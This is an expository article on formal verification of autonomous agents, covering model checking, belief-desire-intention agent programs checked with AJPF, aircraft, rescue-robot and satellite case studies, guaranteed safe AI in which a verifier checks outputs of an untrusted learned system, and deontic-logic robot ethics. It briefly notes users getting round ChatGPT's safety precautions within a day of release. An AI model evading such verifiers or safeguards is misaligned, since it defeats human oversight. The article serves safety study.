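# Verifying an agent's decision procedure or checking the outputs of an untrusted learned system

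## What is verified, and against what

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to circuits, communication protocols and critical software because it covers every possible run of a design, not just the runs they tested. Researchers have also applied it to machines that choose their own actions, such as unmanned aircraft, satellites and rescue robots.

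There are two ways to verify an agent. One is to prove that its decision procedure, meaning the rules or program by which it picks its next action, always chooses acceptably. The other is to check each action or plan it proposes before anything carries it out, without examining the decision procedure. Work on autonomous agents from the 1990s to the 2010s concentrated on the decision procedure. The characteristic method of guaranteed safe AI, a research programme named in 2024, is to check outputs, because it has to deal with learned systems whose internal workings people cannot yet read in any detail.

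### Proof, search and counterexample

A program has an exact meaning, even when nobody can grasp its behaviour intuitively, so it can be analysed mathematically. Verifying it also requires a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates the difference with a milk delivery example. The specification is "one delivery at each store, over the shortest total distance", and the program is the list of streets, turns and stops that achieves it.

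Testing means running the program on some inputs and looking at the results. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), the computer scientist John McCarthy compared this to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, which can't show that the theorem holds for the next number, however many have worked. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent example. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

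A proof covers all the inputs at once. In the prevailing method from the 1960s, a person started from axioms about what each instruction does and derived, line by line, that the program must meet its specification. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, recall that this worked for small programs, although even a short one could need a long proof, but scaled badly to large ones. A finished proof is convenient because a computer can check it, a property that McCarthy's note includes in the notion of a proof.

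Model checking, which Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France proposed independently in the early 1980s, replaces the derivation with a search. Take a crossing with two traffic lights, each of them red, amber or green, so that the pair has nine possible states. Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time. Here it could be

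G ¬(green₁ ∧ green₂),

which means that at every moment it is false that both lights are green. The model checker starts from the initial state, say both red, and applies every step that the controller's program allows. It records the states it reaches and goes on until no new ones turn up. If the state with two green lights is not among them, the property holds for every run of the controller, however long. If it is among them, the model checker returns the path that led there: both red, then one green, then both green. Such a path is a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues rate this feature above almost everything else about the method, and say that some people use model checking for the counterexamples alone.

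A controller that kept both lights red forever would pass this check. To exclude it, the specification needs another clause, G(waiting → F green), where F means "eventually". This clause requires that whenever a car waits at a light, that light eventually turns green. Computer scientists call a requirement that nothing bad ever happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. It is easy to leave one out, and a model checker cannot detect the omission.

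Exhaustive search gets harder as the number of states grows. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ states, so forty three-coloured lights can have more than 10¹⁹. Listing states one at a time works up to about a million. Symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states by compact formulas, raised the limit past 10²⁰ and later past 10¹²⁰ for some designs. Engineers also use abstraction, replacing the system with a coarser model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If no run of the coarse model goes wrong, no run of the real system does either. But a counterexample in the coarse model may depend on a step that the real system can't take, in which case the engineers refine the model and search again.

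### Why every proof is relative to a model

A traffic controller can meet the specification above and still endanger vehicles. Smith once saw a tractor get into trouble at an intersection because it moved more slowly than the system's model of traffic assumed, and the cross-light turned green when the tractor was only halfway across. The specification covers only the lights, and this can happen without two of them ever being green at once.

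Smith argued that before people write a program, they form a model of the world that includes certain objects and quantities and leaves out everything else. Both the program and its specification are written in terms of that model. A so-called proof of correctness then shows that these two formal descriptions are compatible, but not that the model fits the world. Smith held that there was no theory of how models relate to the world, and he wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

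Smith's leading example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would have made no difference, because the designers' model left out the moon and a specification written in the same terms would have left it out too. Simulation does not solve this problem, because a simulator is also built on a model.

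A specification can also fail to capture what its writer wanted. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer correctly proves that it does so, enters 14 hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then revises the specification to forbid 1, but a program correctly proved to meet the new version could still return −1 and −14.

Verification is still useful (Smith himself says that attempts at proof uncover many errors), but any guarantee depends on its assumptions. *Model Checking* calls for a checkable relation between a system and its model, so that whatever holds for the model also holds for the system. By 2009 this was fairly straightforward for circuits but harder for software, and nobody knew how to do it for hardware and software together at the same level of detail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research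 Priorities* (2025) says formal verification provides a "100% guarantee" given specified assumptions. Everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold is usually called the trusted base, which includes the specification, the hardware and the tool that did the checking.

The property being verified determines how much of the world must be modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that one can state and verify a relation between a system's inputs and outputs without describing its surroundings. Verifying a claim about outcomes, such as that nobody comes to harm, requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of what would happen in the environment if the system's output were put into effect.

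### Written rules and learned weights

Early researchers verified programs whose rules a person could read. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that computes its choices from explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is pursuing). A "belief" here is only an entry in a data store. In a typical rule from *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes that it has money but no food, adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A reader can see from the rule why the agent went to the shop. A specification can also refer directly to the agent's beliefs and goals, because they are named items in the program.

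A learned policy is a mapping from observations to actions, learned through training and usually held in a neural network. The network takes an observation as a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this over many layers to produce a score for each possible action. Training adjusts the weights over many examples or trials to improve the outputs on some measure. Programmers don't choose the individual weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "another aircraft is approaching".

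Such a network is still an exact mathematical object, so one can prove things about it. There is a large literature on such proofs, and according to Dalrymple and colleagues, the specifications typically concern the network's inputs and outputs. The network lacks a readable vocabulary for what happens in between. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs. That is difficult when the system is a black box, meaning that people use its inputs and outputs without relying on any understanding of its internal workings.

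### From agent programs to guaranteed safe AI

Software agents became prominent as an idea in the 1980s, and the philosopher Michael Bratman's book on intentions and plans appeared in 1987. Programming languages for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents followed, most of them descended from AgentSpeak, which adapted logic programming to beliefs and intentions. By 2006, Bordini, Fisher, Visser and Wooldridge had published a method for model checking multi-agent programs, and by 2012 Dennis and colleagues had extended an existing Java model checker to search the runs of agent programs in a range of languages. Meanwhile, researchers on robot ethics were building explicit ethical constraints into robots. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher (2015) regards a robot's "ethical governor", the component that holds its behaviour to such constraints, as essentially one more agent to verify.

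Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote in 2013 that systems controlled by neural networks or genetic algorithms can act autonomously, but that the reasons for their actions are "often quite opaque", which makes the systems very difficult to develop, control and analyse. They therefore put such components in a lower layer of their architecture. The top layer is an agent that makes the discrete, high-level choices, and they verify it formally. The middle layer handles continuous control, with neural networks alongside conventional control systems, and here they recommend mathematical analysis and testing in simulation. The bottom layer is the hardware, which is tested in real environments. In an aircraft, the autopilot holds the course, while the agent decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. Fisher describes the agent as taking over the decisions that the human pilot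 used to make.

That arrangement works as long as the important choices stay in the readable layer, but in many later systems they did not. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described self-driving cars that used deep neural networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. Large language models that write code had no separate agent program on top to verify.

Several proposals for getting guarantees about learned systems appeared between 2020 and 2024, including Szegedy's plan for automatically translating mathematics into formal language, Seshia and colleagues' principles for verified AI, and Tegmark and Omohundro's case for provably safe systems. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), whose seventeen authors include most of the people behind these proposals, grouped them under the name guaranteed safe AI. They share a design in which a checker, which the paper calls a "verifier",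 uses a world model to assess a system against a specification. The paper does not present this three-part design as new and traces it to a program that Newell and Simon published in 1961.

Their definition is broader than the summary "from agents to outputs" suggests. The guarantee may concern the AI or its output, and they allow verification both before deployment and during operation. In the formal version, given in an appendix, the checker's argument is a whole policy, which is a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. Approving a black box's outputs one by one is therefore the characteristic option, but not the only one. Even the whole-policy version differs from the older work, though, because it does not depend on a system's reasons. Two systems with different internals count as the same policy if they respond identically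 to every history.

How far the programme can go is unsettled. *The Singapore Consensus* judged in 2025 that present methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, but that continued work might make them practical. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analysed, and keep refining them. Both the system under test and part of what its guarantee is measured against would then be learned.

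### Two aircraft head-on

We can compare the approaches using one example. Two aircraft are 5 km apart at the same height, flying directly towards each other at 75 m/s each. The gap closes at 150 m/s, so they will meet after about 33 seconds if neither turns. One of them has an automated pilot, which must decide when to turn.

Under the British Rules of the Air, if two aircraft are flying straight at each other and might collide, both must turn right. Fisher, Dennis and Webster used this rule as a requirement for the agent of an unmanned aircraft. The setting also suits mathematics. Despite his doubts about models, Smith counted the flight paths of aircraft coming into airports among the more systematic domains, where the relevant objects and relations are comparatively clear beforehand.

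Engineers can verify the decision procedure in the pilot's program by checking that it always chooses to turn when it believes there is a threat of collision. This specification relates a belief to a choice. The model must contain the program and the reports that might reach it from its sensors, but it need not contain the other aircraft. The verification can be done on the ground, once for each version of the program.

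One can instead check whether a particular proposed manoeuvre, such as a turn, will keep the aircraft apart. If *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₂(*t*) are the two positions at time *t*, and *d* is the smallest acceptable distance, the specification is that |*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₂(*t*)| ≥ *d* at every moment until the aircraft have passed each other. Checking this requires a world model that includes the dynamics of both aircraft, the wind, measurement errors and whatever the other pilot might do. The check doesn't depend on how the manoeuvre was produced, so the proposer, the untrusted system that suggests it, could be a neural network of any size. But each proposal needs a new check, and in this case the checker has well under 33 seconds to complete it.

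The 2024 formal definition also allows the question about separation to cover the whole policy, so that it becomes whether every manoeuvre this pilot could ever propose will keep the aircraft apart. Like the question about the pilot's program, this question is about the pilot, but answering it still requires the world model, and it still does not concern what the pilot believes.

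## The case for verifying the decision-maker: belief-desire-intention agents

We can prove that an automated pilot always chooses to turn when it believes it is at risk of collision only if its program contains beliefs and choices that the specification can refer to. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have both. The idea behind them came from a theory of human planning by Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has stopped weighing whether to go. They work out how to reach the station and turn down anything that would make them late. A reasoner with limited time needs such commitments because it can't reconsider everything at every moment.

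In the early 1990s the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built a formal logic on this idea, combining a logic of time with separate logics for belief, desire and intention. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, beliefs follow a system called KD45, which requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent and the agent to be right about what it does and does not believe. Desires and intentions follow the weaker KD, which requires only consistency. The programming languages that followed kept the vocabulary but simplified the logic. In a typical one, an intention is a goal for which the agent has already selected a plan.

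### Plans and the reasoning cycle

Gwendolen is a BDI language that Louise Dennis and Berndt Farwer designed for verification. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of initial beliefs, initial goals and plans of the form

trigger : guard ← body.

The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. If the event occurs and the guard holds, the agent can carry out the body, which is a list of steps called deeds. A deed can add a belief (written +b) or delete one (−b), adopt a goal (+!g), or call an action such as moving to a new position, which ordinary control software then performs. In a guard, B b means that the agent believes b, and ~B b means that it does not believe b, which is not the same as believing that b is false.

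Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, use a cleaning robot to show how an intention develops. The robot adopts the goal of cleaning and selects a plan with two deeds. The first is to go to room 1 if it believes the room is dirty, and the second is to vacuum it. When the robot reaches the first deed, going to room 1 becomes a new goal. The plan for that goal adds three deeds to the intention's stack, above the vacuuming (work out a route, follow it, enter the room). Each row also records the event that put it there, so a reader can trace any action back to the goal it serves.

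An interpreter runs the program in a repeated reasoning cycle. It reads the sensors and updates the agent's beliefs, processes messages, selects an intention, selects a plan if the intention needs one, and executes the next deed. By default it takes the first intention in a queue and the first plan that applies, so the order in which a programmer lists the plans can change what the agent does.

### How AJPF searches an agent program

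Dennis and her colleagues verify Gwendolen programs with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), an extension of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) reported early experiments with AJPF. Most model checkers search a hand-written model of a program, but AJPF runs the program itself. The Gwendolen interpreter is written in Java, and Java PathFinder executes the interpreter as it runs the agent.

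An ordinary execution follows one path. Java PathFinder runs the program on a modified virtual machine, the software that carries out Java instructions, and records every point where the execution could have gone another way. After finishing one path, it returns to such a point and takes a different branch. Meanwhile, a second component checks for violations. As Fisher explains, the tool negates the required property and turns the negation into an automaton, a small abstract machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. The automaton advances in step with the program. If it accepts a run, that run is a counterexample, and if the search ends without one, every run has the property.

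Properties combine temporal logic with statements about the agent. Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", which the traffic-light example wrote as G and F, because G now stands for a goal. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define the operators as follows:

- B f: the statement f follows from the agent's stored beliefs.
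- G f: f is one of the agent's goals.
- I f: f is one of its goals, and it has selected a plan that can achieve f.
- A f: the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it.

Another operator, P f, means that f is true in the simulated environment. In each case f must be a simple statement, with no "if", "not" or "eventually".

To give the agent something to perceive, the researchers list the perceptions that could reach it and write an environment that supplies or withholds each one at random, instead of simulating rubble or weather. AJPF explores every outcome of each random choice, so it covers every combination of the listed perceptions. With *n* yes/no perceptions, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs each time the agent looks, which is 1,024 for ten perceptions and more than a million for twenty. Over *k* rounds there can be 2ⁿᵏ sequences of inputs, although AJPF doesn't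 search again from a state it has already visited.

### A rescue robot checked by hand

One of the agents in the 2013 study is a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors. We can check a smaller version by hand. It searches only two squares, a and b, starting in a. It has two yes/no perceptions: human, when its sensors detect a person in the current square, and low_battery. Its goal is can_leave, and it has three plans:

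```
1  +!can_leave : { B human }            ← +found, +can_leave
2  +!can_leave : { ~B human, B at(a) }  ← -at(a), +at(b), move_to(b)
3  +!can_leave : { ~B human, B at(b) }  ← +area_empty, +can_leave
```

The robot keeps applying plans until it believes can_leave. The property to check is

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)),

which means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

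In square a there are four possible inputs. The two that include human lead to plan 1, which records found and then can_leave, so the property holds. The other two lead to plan 2, which moves the robot to b. The property still holds because the robot does not yet believe it can leave. In b there are again four possible inputs. The two that include human lead to plan 1, and the other two lead to plan 3, which records area_empty before can_leave. Two runs end in a, and the other two each split into four in b, which makes ten runs. None violates the property. The battery makes no difference because it does not appear in any plan.

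Now suppose that the programmer wants to save the robot when its battery runs low, and adds a plan at the top of the list:

```
0  +!can_leave : { B low_battery }      ← +can_leave
```

The search then finds a counterexample in which the robot is in square a, perceives low_battery but not human, selects plan 0 and comes to believe can_leave without believing either found or area_empty. A more serious fault occurs when the robot perceives both human and low_battery. Plan 0 still comes first, so the robot leaves without recording the survivor it detected. A programmer who tested the new plan only in an empty square would miss this fault.

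The counterexample could mean that either the program or the property is wrong. The programmer might decide that a robot with a failing battery should be allowed to leave, and add "∨ B low_battery" to the right-hand side of the property. The faulty program would then pass, even though it still allows the run in which the robot abandons a survivor. To exclude that run, the programmer would need another requirement, such as □(B human → ◇B found).

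Small details of the program also matter. If plan 1 recorded can_leave before found, the robot would violate the property for the length of one deed. AJPF might not report this violation, because each interpreter's designers decide at which points in the reasoning cycle the interpreter notifies the model checker of a new state.

### What the aircraft rule guarantees

Fisher, Dennis and Webster took their requirement for head-on encounters from an earlier study. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans that taxies, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. They translated the British rule that both aircraft must turn right into

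□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)),

and AJPF verified it. This establishes that in every state the program can reach, whatever reports arrive from the simulated sensors, navigation system and air traffic controller, the agent's beliefs include direction(right) if they include objectIsApproaching.

Verifying the property does not establish that the sensors will detect the other aircraft, that the agent's own aircraft will respond to the controls, or that it will turn early or sharply enough. The other pilot might not turn right, and the property does not specify a minimum distance.

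The property also has a less obvious gap, because the program itself records both of the beliefs in it. In the plan that Webster and colleagues print for this situation, the agent deletes its old direction, records the new one as right, and only then records objectIsApproaching. The sensor's original warning is stored under another name. A program that received the warning but never ran this plan would therefore satisfy the property, because it would never believe objectIsApproaching. To rule that out, one would also need a liveness property requiring that whenever the agent has the warning, it eventually believes that its direction is right. This requirement plays the same role as the clause that stops a traffic controller from keeping every light red.

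The study also covered a rule that an aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and a rule against taxiing without permission. The researchers chose the aerodrome rule partly because it can conflict with the head-on rule, in which case their agent gives priority to avoiding a collision. To test whether AJPF would detect a typical programming mistake, they removed this priority, so the aircraft began turning right to avoid the other one and then turned left to navigate. AJPF reported a violation of the head-on rule. Since the researchers planted the error themselves, this shows only that the method can catch a mistake of this kind.

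They then gave the agent some of what pilots call airmanship. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The improved agent turns left in that case, so it no longer satisfies the original property. The researchers replaced that property with three, one for an aircraft that seems to intend a right turn, one for a left turn and one for an unknown intention, and the agent satisfied all three. They see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, because a good human pilot would also depart from the letter of a rule to stay safe. But the specification did not come from the rulebook alone, since someone had to decide which exceptions a competent pilot would make and write them down.

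### Never knowingly

*Verifying autonomous systems* states the general aim as a formula:

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ.

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. It may still cause harm, but only because its information was wrong or incomplete. The three researchers think the most crucial thing to verify about an autonomous system is that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

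They defend it on two grounds. First, nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to, but the agent's internal choices are finite and can be searched exhaustively. Second, they want to judge the agent roughly as we judge people. We regard someone as acting safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see. The distinction between accidental and deliberate danger matters for responsibility and certification.

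Dennis and her co-authors describe the change as replacing the usual safety property □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad. They explain the second formula as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that is the weaker property □¬B bad. The formula □B¬bad requires the agent to believe at every moment that things are not bad, so an agent with no opinion would violate it while satisfying □¬B bad. Anyone writing such a specification has to choose between the two, and the choice matters most for an agent whose sensors have failed.

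AJPF can't check the general formula as it stands, because the operator B applies only to simple statements and "φ → ◇bad" is not one. The researchers verify particular cases instead. For a car, for instance, they proved □(A accelerate → B safe), which means that whenever the car's last action was to accelerate, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The belief "safe" replaces the whole prediction about bad outcomes, and some other part of the system has to calculate correctly whether the distance is safe.

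An ignorant agent can easily satisfy the guarantee, because an agent with no beliefs about the consequences of its actions never knowingly does anything dangerous. Fisher, Dennis and Webster address this objection by separating the analysis of whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from the analysis of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article covers only the first. The guarantee is worth having when engineers can also supply the second, by testing sensors or analysing control systems, and the method includes a way to combine the results.

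### From beliefs to outcomes

Computer scientists call the technique assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that one component behaves properly as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption, show separately that the assumption holds, and combine the two results by logical deduction.

The full rescue robot searches a three-by-three grid. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, then for every square on the grid it eventually believes it has been there. This concerns only beliefs. Dennis and colleagues then added three assumptions:

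- The robot believes it sees a person exactly when the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person stays in one square.

From these it follows that the robot will actually find the person. Suppose it never believed that it saw anyone. By the result from AJPF, it would eventually believe it was in the person's square. By the second assumption it would really be there, and by the first it would believe that it saw the person, a contradiction. So at some point it believes it sees someone, and by the first assumption it is right. The researchers also confirmed the argument for the three-by-three grid with an automated prover. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

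The same approach works for teams, such as the searcher and a second robot that lifts rubble. The researchers used AJPF to show that the searcher, on finding someone, eventually sends the lifter a message, and that the lifter, on receiving one, eventually believes the person is free. If messages always arrive, these results together imply that whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter eventually believes the person is free. AJPF never has to search the two robots' joint states, which would be far more numerous. In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. That report isn't guaranteed, so the researchers proved the weaker property that once the lifter believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

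The car example builds on an existing proof. Loos and colleagues had used a theorem prover to show that cars avoid collisions if they keep a safe distance, calculated from their positions, speeds, braking power and reaction time. Their model allowed a car to do anything within those limits. Dennis and her co-authors added an agent with goals. It tries to drive at the speed limit, keeps to the left lane and overtakes on the right, as the British Highway Code requires. AJPF verified that the agent accelerates or changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe. If the system calculates "safe" correctly, the added goals do not take the agent outside the limits on which the collision proof depends.

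This division of labour is a large part of the case for verifying the decision procedure separately. The main alternative at the time was the hybrid automaton, which combines discrete states with equations for continuous motion and describes the machine and its surroundings in one model. It can yield results about physical outcomes, but it is poorly suited to complicated decisions. Analysts therefore often replaced the decision-making with a free choice among all its possible results, and got false alarms about choices the real program would have rejected. The assume-guarantee version also states its assumptions about the world in the theorem, where a reader can dispute them, while in a single large model they tend to be hidden in the code.

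### What the satellite study found

The rescue robot was written as a demonstration, but Dennis and her colleagues had already built the satellite software to control groups of satellites in low Earth orbit, where a ground station can see each one for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. One layer of the software turns continuous measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into simple beliefs, such as "a thruster is broken". To find out what the agent could perceive, the researchers read this layer's code and listed every belief it might assert. They also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so that perceptions change only when the agent acts.

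The verification could not prove that a satellite always believes it is on its path, because gas venting from a broken fuel line can push it off. It did prove that whenever the agent notices it has left the path, it eventually intends to return. Other results depend on explicit assumptions. For example, if a request for a route always produces one, and following the route always brings the satellite to the middle of the formation, then the agent eventually believes that it is holding that position.

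The researchers ran the checks on a dual-core laptop. The table gives some of their results, with the number of yes/no perceptions or messages the environment could supply.

| Property verified | Yes/no inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite comes to believe it is holding its position; thrusters cannot fail | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, but one thruster can break and repairs always succeed | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
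| Satellite comes to believe it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken; any of three can break | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader comes to believe that four satellites have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 4 | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| Whenever the leader believes the satellites form a square, it later believes they form a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

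Verification time depends on the number of inputs, the property and the program, which all affect the number of states, and on how long each state takes to generate. The problems checked here are small, and when the researchers tried to extend the result about successful repairs from one thruster to all three, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

The study's best evidence for the method is the faults it uncovered. Before any model checking, the team had tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical test satellites, which people could push off course. AJPF then exposed cases that the agent's plans did not cover. In one, a report of a newly broken thruster arrives after the agent has abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent has repaired is reported broken again. The team added plans for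 both. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another bug, in which a satellite ordered to go somewhere else while it was dealing with a broken fuel line could try to move to two places at once. Nobody had planted these faults. They depend on events arriving in an order that testers find hard to anticipate but that an exhaustive search covers.

The verification covers only the inputs on the list. The researchers drew up the lists by hand and wanted to automate this step so that they would not overlook any inputs. They also excluded corrupted messages and malicious agents. The lists can also include combinations that seem impossible. In the car study, AJPF checked cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once. Checking these may be wasted effort, or it may be useful because a faulty sensor could report them.

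### Speed and later work

AJPF is slow, partly because it executes real code on a virtual machine that runs on another virtual machine. Webster and colleagues first wrote a simpler version of their aircraft agent for SPIN, a standard model checker, and SPIN verified a rule in milliseconds, while AJPF took minutes to hours on the Gwendolen version. But AJPF checks the program that will run, whereas SPIN checks a separate model that may differ from it. This advantage disappears if the deployed aircraft uses software written in another language and the Gwendolen agent is only a model of that software.

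Dennis, Fisher and Webster combined the two approaches in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. AJPF runs the agent program once to generate a model of its behaviour, then exports the model to SPIN or PRISM, which handles probabilities. They argue that this can make checking more efficient and allows richer specifications. Probabilities matter because the earlier proofs rely on absolute assumptions, while real sensors are only mostly reliable. The 2013 study gives an example of a desirable theorem: if sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, there is a 97% chance that the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state.

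Learning was a harder problem because all these proofs concern a fixed set of plans, and an agent that acquires a new plan is a different program. Dennis and her co-authors suggested that an agent might use the same techniques to test a new plan against its safety constraints before adopting it, but in 2013 they had only begun to work on this.

Other groups also used these tools. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed a simulated taxi in Gwendolen that drives around a grid with fixed obstacles. The property they report in detail is that when the taxi can't avoid a crash, it chooses the direction that would cause the least damage to the vehicle, rated as low, moderate or high. AJPF verified this for every combination of obstacles. This specification requires the agent to rank bad options, whereas the earlier ones only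 forbade options that the agent believed to be bad.

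## Robots that reason from an explicit ethical code

The aircraft agent turns right because its programmers wrote plans that follow the Rules of the Air. Other researchers wanted a robot to store the rules themselves as formulas and deduce from them what it may do. A hospital could then choose its own code of conduct, and each of the robot's decisions would come with a proof that staff could read.

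### Obligation, permission and prohibition

These researchers used deontic logic, the branch of symbolic logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The standard version adds one operator, ○, to ordinary logic, where ○P means that P ought to be the case. P is forbidden if ○¬P holds, and permitted if it is not forbidden, which is written ¬○¬P. The axiom ○P → ¬○¬P excludes contradictory duties. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) explains that, because of this axiom, there is always an ideal world in which everything that ought to be the case is the case.

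Standard deontic logic does not identify who has a duty. "The patient ought to receive the drug" leaves open whether a nurse or a robot should bring it. In a logic that John Horty published in 2001, ⊙ₐP means that agent *a* ought to see to it that P, and ΔₐP means that *a* does see to it. An agent sees to it that P if its choice guarantees P, whatever the other agents choose. A nurse who goes to the ward sees to it that she is there, but not that the doctor joins her.

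### Acting only on proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform an action only if it is provably permissible under a code that human overseers have chosen. The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except where actions tie or conflict. The overseers may pick any ethical theory or mix several, such as a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a stricter one for mercy killing. Engineers translate the code into formulas, then add axioms about time and action and facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. If automated reasoning reaches no verdict, the robot stops and people settle the question.

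They argued mainly that people need grounds for trusting such a robot, and they saw proof as the only alternative to relying on tests. They also pointed out that ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from them, so a version in formal logic stays close to the original. They wanted the proofs in natural deduction, the style in which mathematicians reason, because only specialists can follow the proofs that many automated provers produce.

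Their example is set in an imagined hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists (*term*), and R2 could delay the drug to save money (*delay*). The best outcome is that neither happens. *Delay* alone is bad, *term* alone is very bad, and both together are worst.

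For each of the four candidate codes, the table gives the duties, the outcomes that remain possible if the robots comply, and whether the best outcome can be proved from the code.

| Code | Duties | Possible outcomes | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ⊙₁ term | Very bad or worst | No |
| O | ⊙₂ ¬delay | Best or very bad | No |
| J* | ⊙₁ term, ⊙₂ delay | Worst | No |
| O* | ⊙₂ ¬delay, ⊙₁ ¬term | Best | Yes |

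The exercise is useful for a code like O, which sounds humane but contains no rule about R1. R1 could therefore comply with the code and still end the life support.

To get from duties to outcomes, Bringsjord and colleagues also had to assume that the robots meet every "stringent" obligation (⊙ₐ⊙ₐP → ΔₐP) and that the duties in the codes are stringent. They therefore proved that robots which comply with O* bring about the best outcome, but not that any robot's software complies. Furbach and colleagues later confirmed the result in standard deontic logic, using a general-purpose theorem prover that took about 2.6 seconds. Their proof has the same limit, because it concerns the ideal worlds in which the robots do as they ought.

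The example also tests codes before deployment, and does not show a robot proving that an action is permissible while it works. The two tests can give different answers. Under O, R1 could not prove that ending the life support is permitted, so it could not end it. But it could not prove that continuing is permitted either, so it would have to stop and call for help, which may not be safe for a robot in charge of life support.

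### Broken duties and slow proofs

Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that their conditions offer no guidance once somebody has done wrong. They illustrated this with a puzzle the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let *s* be "Jones performs the surgery" and *t* be "Jones tells the patient that he will".

1. ○s: Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
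3. ¬s → ○¬t: if he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he does not perform it.

All four sentences could easily be true in a real hospital. But the first two imply ○t, the last two imply ○¬t, and the axiom against contradictory duties rules out both holding together. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot reasoning from them could prove any action permissible. Other deontic logics avoid the problem, and in 2006 the three researchers were still trying to adapt and mechanise them.

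They also considered speed, estimating that a code, its axioms and the facts about a workplace would come to no more than four million formulas, and they argued that provers could already handle sets of that size fast enough. But speed depends on more than the number of formulas. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello had encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system for building and checking proofs. Lyon and van Berkel (2024) write in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* that this work did not ensure that a search for a proof would end, construct explicit proofs automatically, or explain why a search had failed. If a search might never end, a robot that may not act without a proof cannot tell whether to keep waiting.

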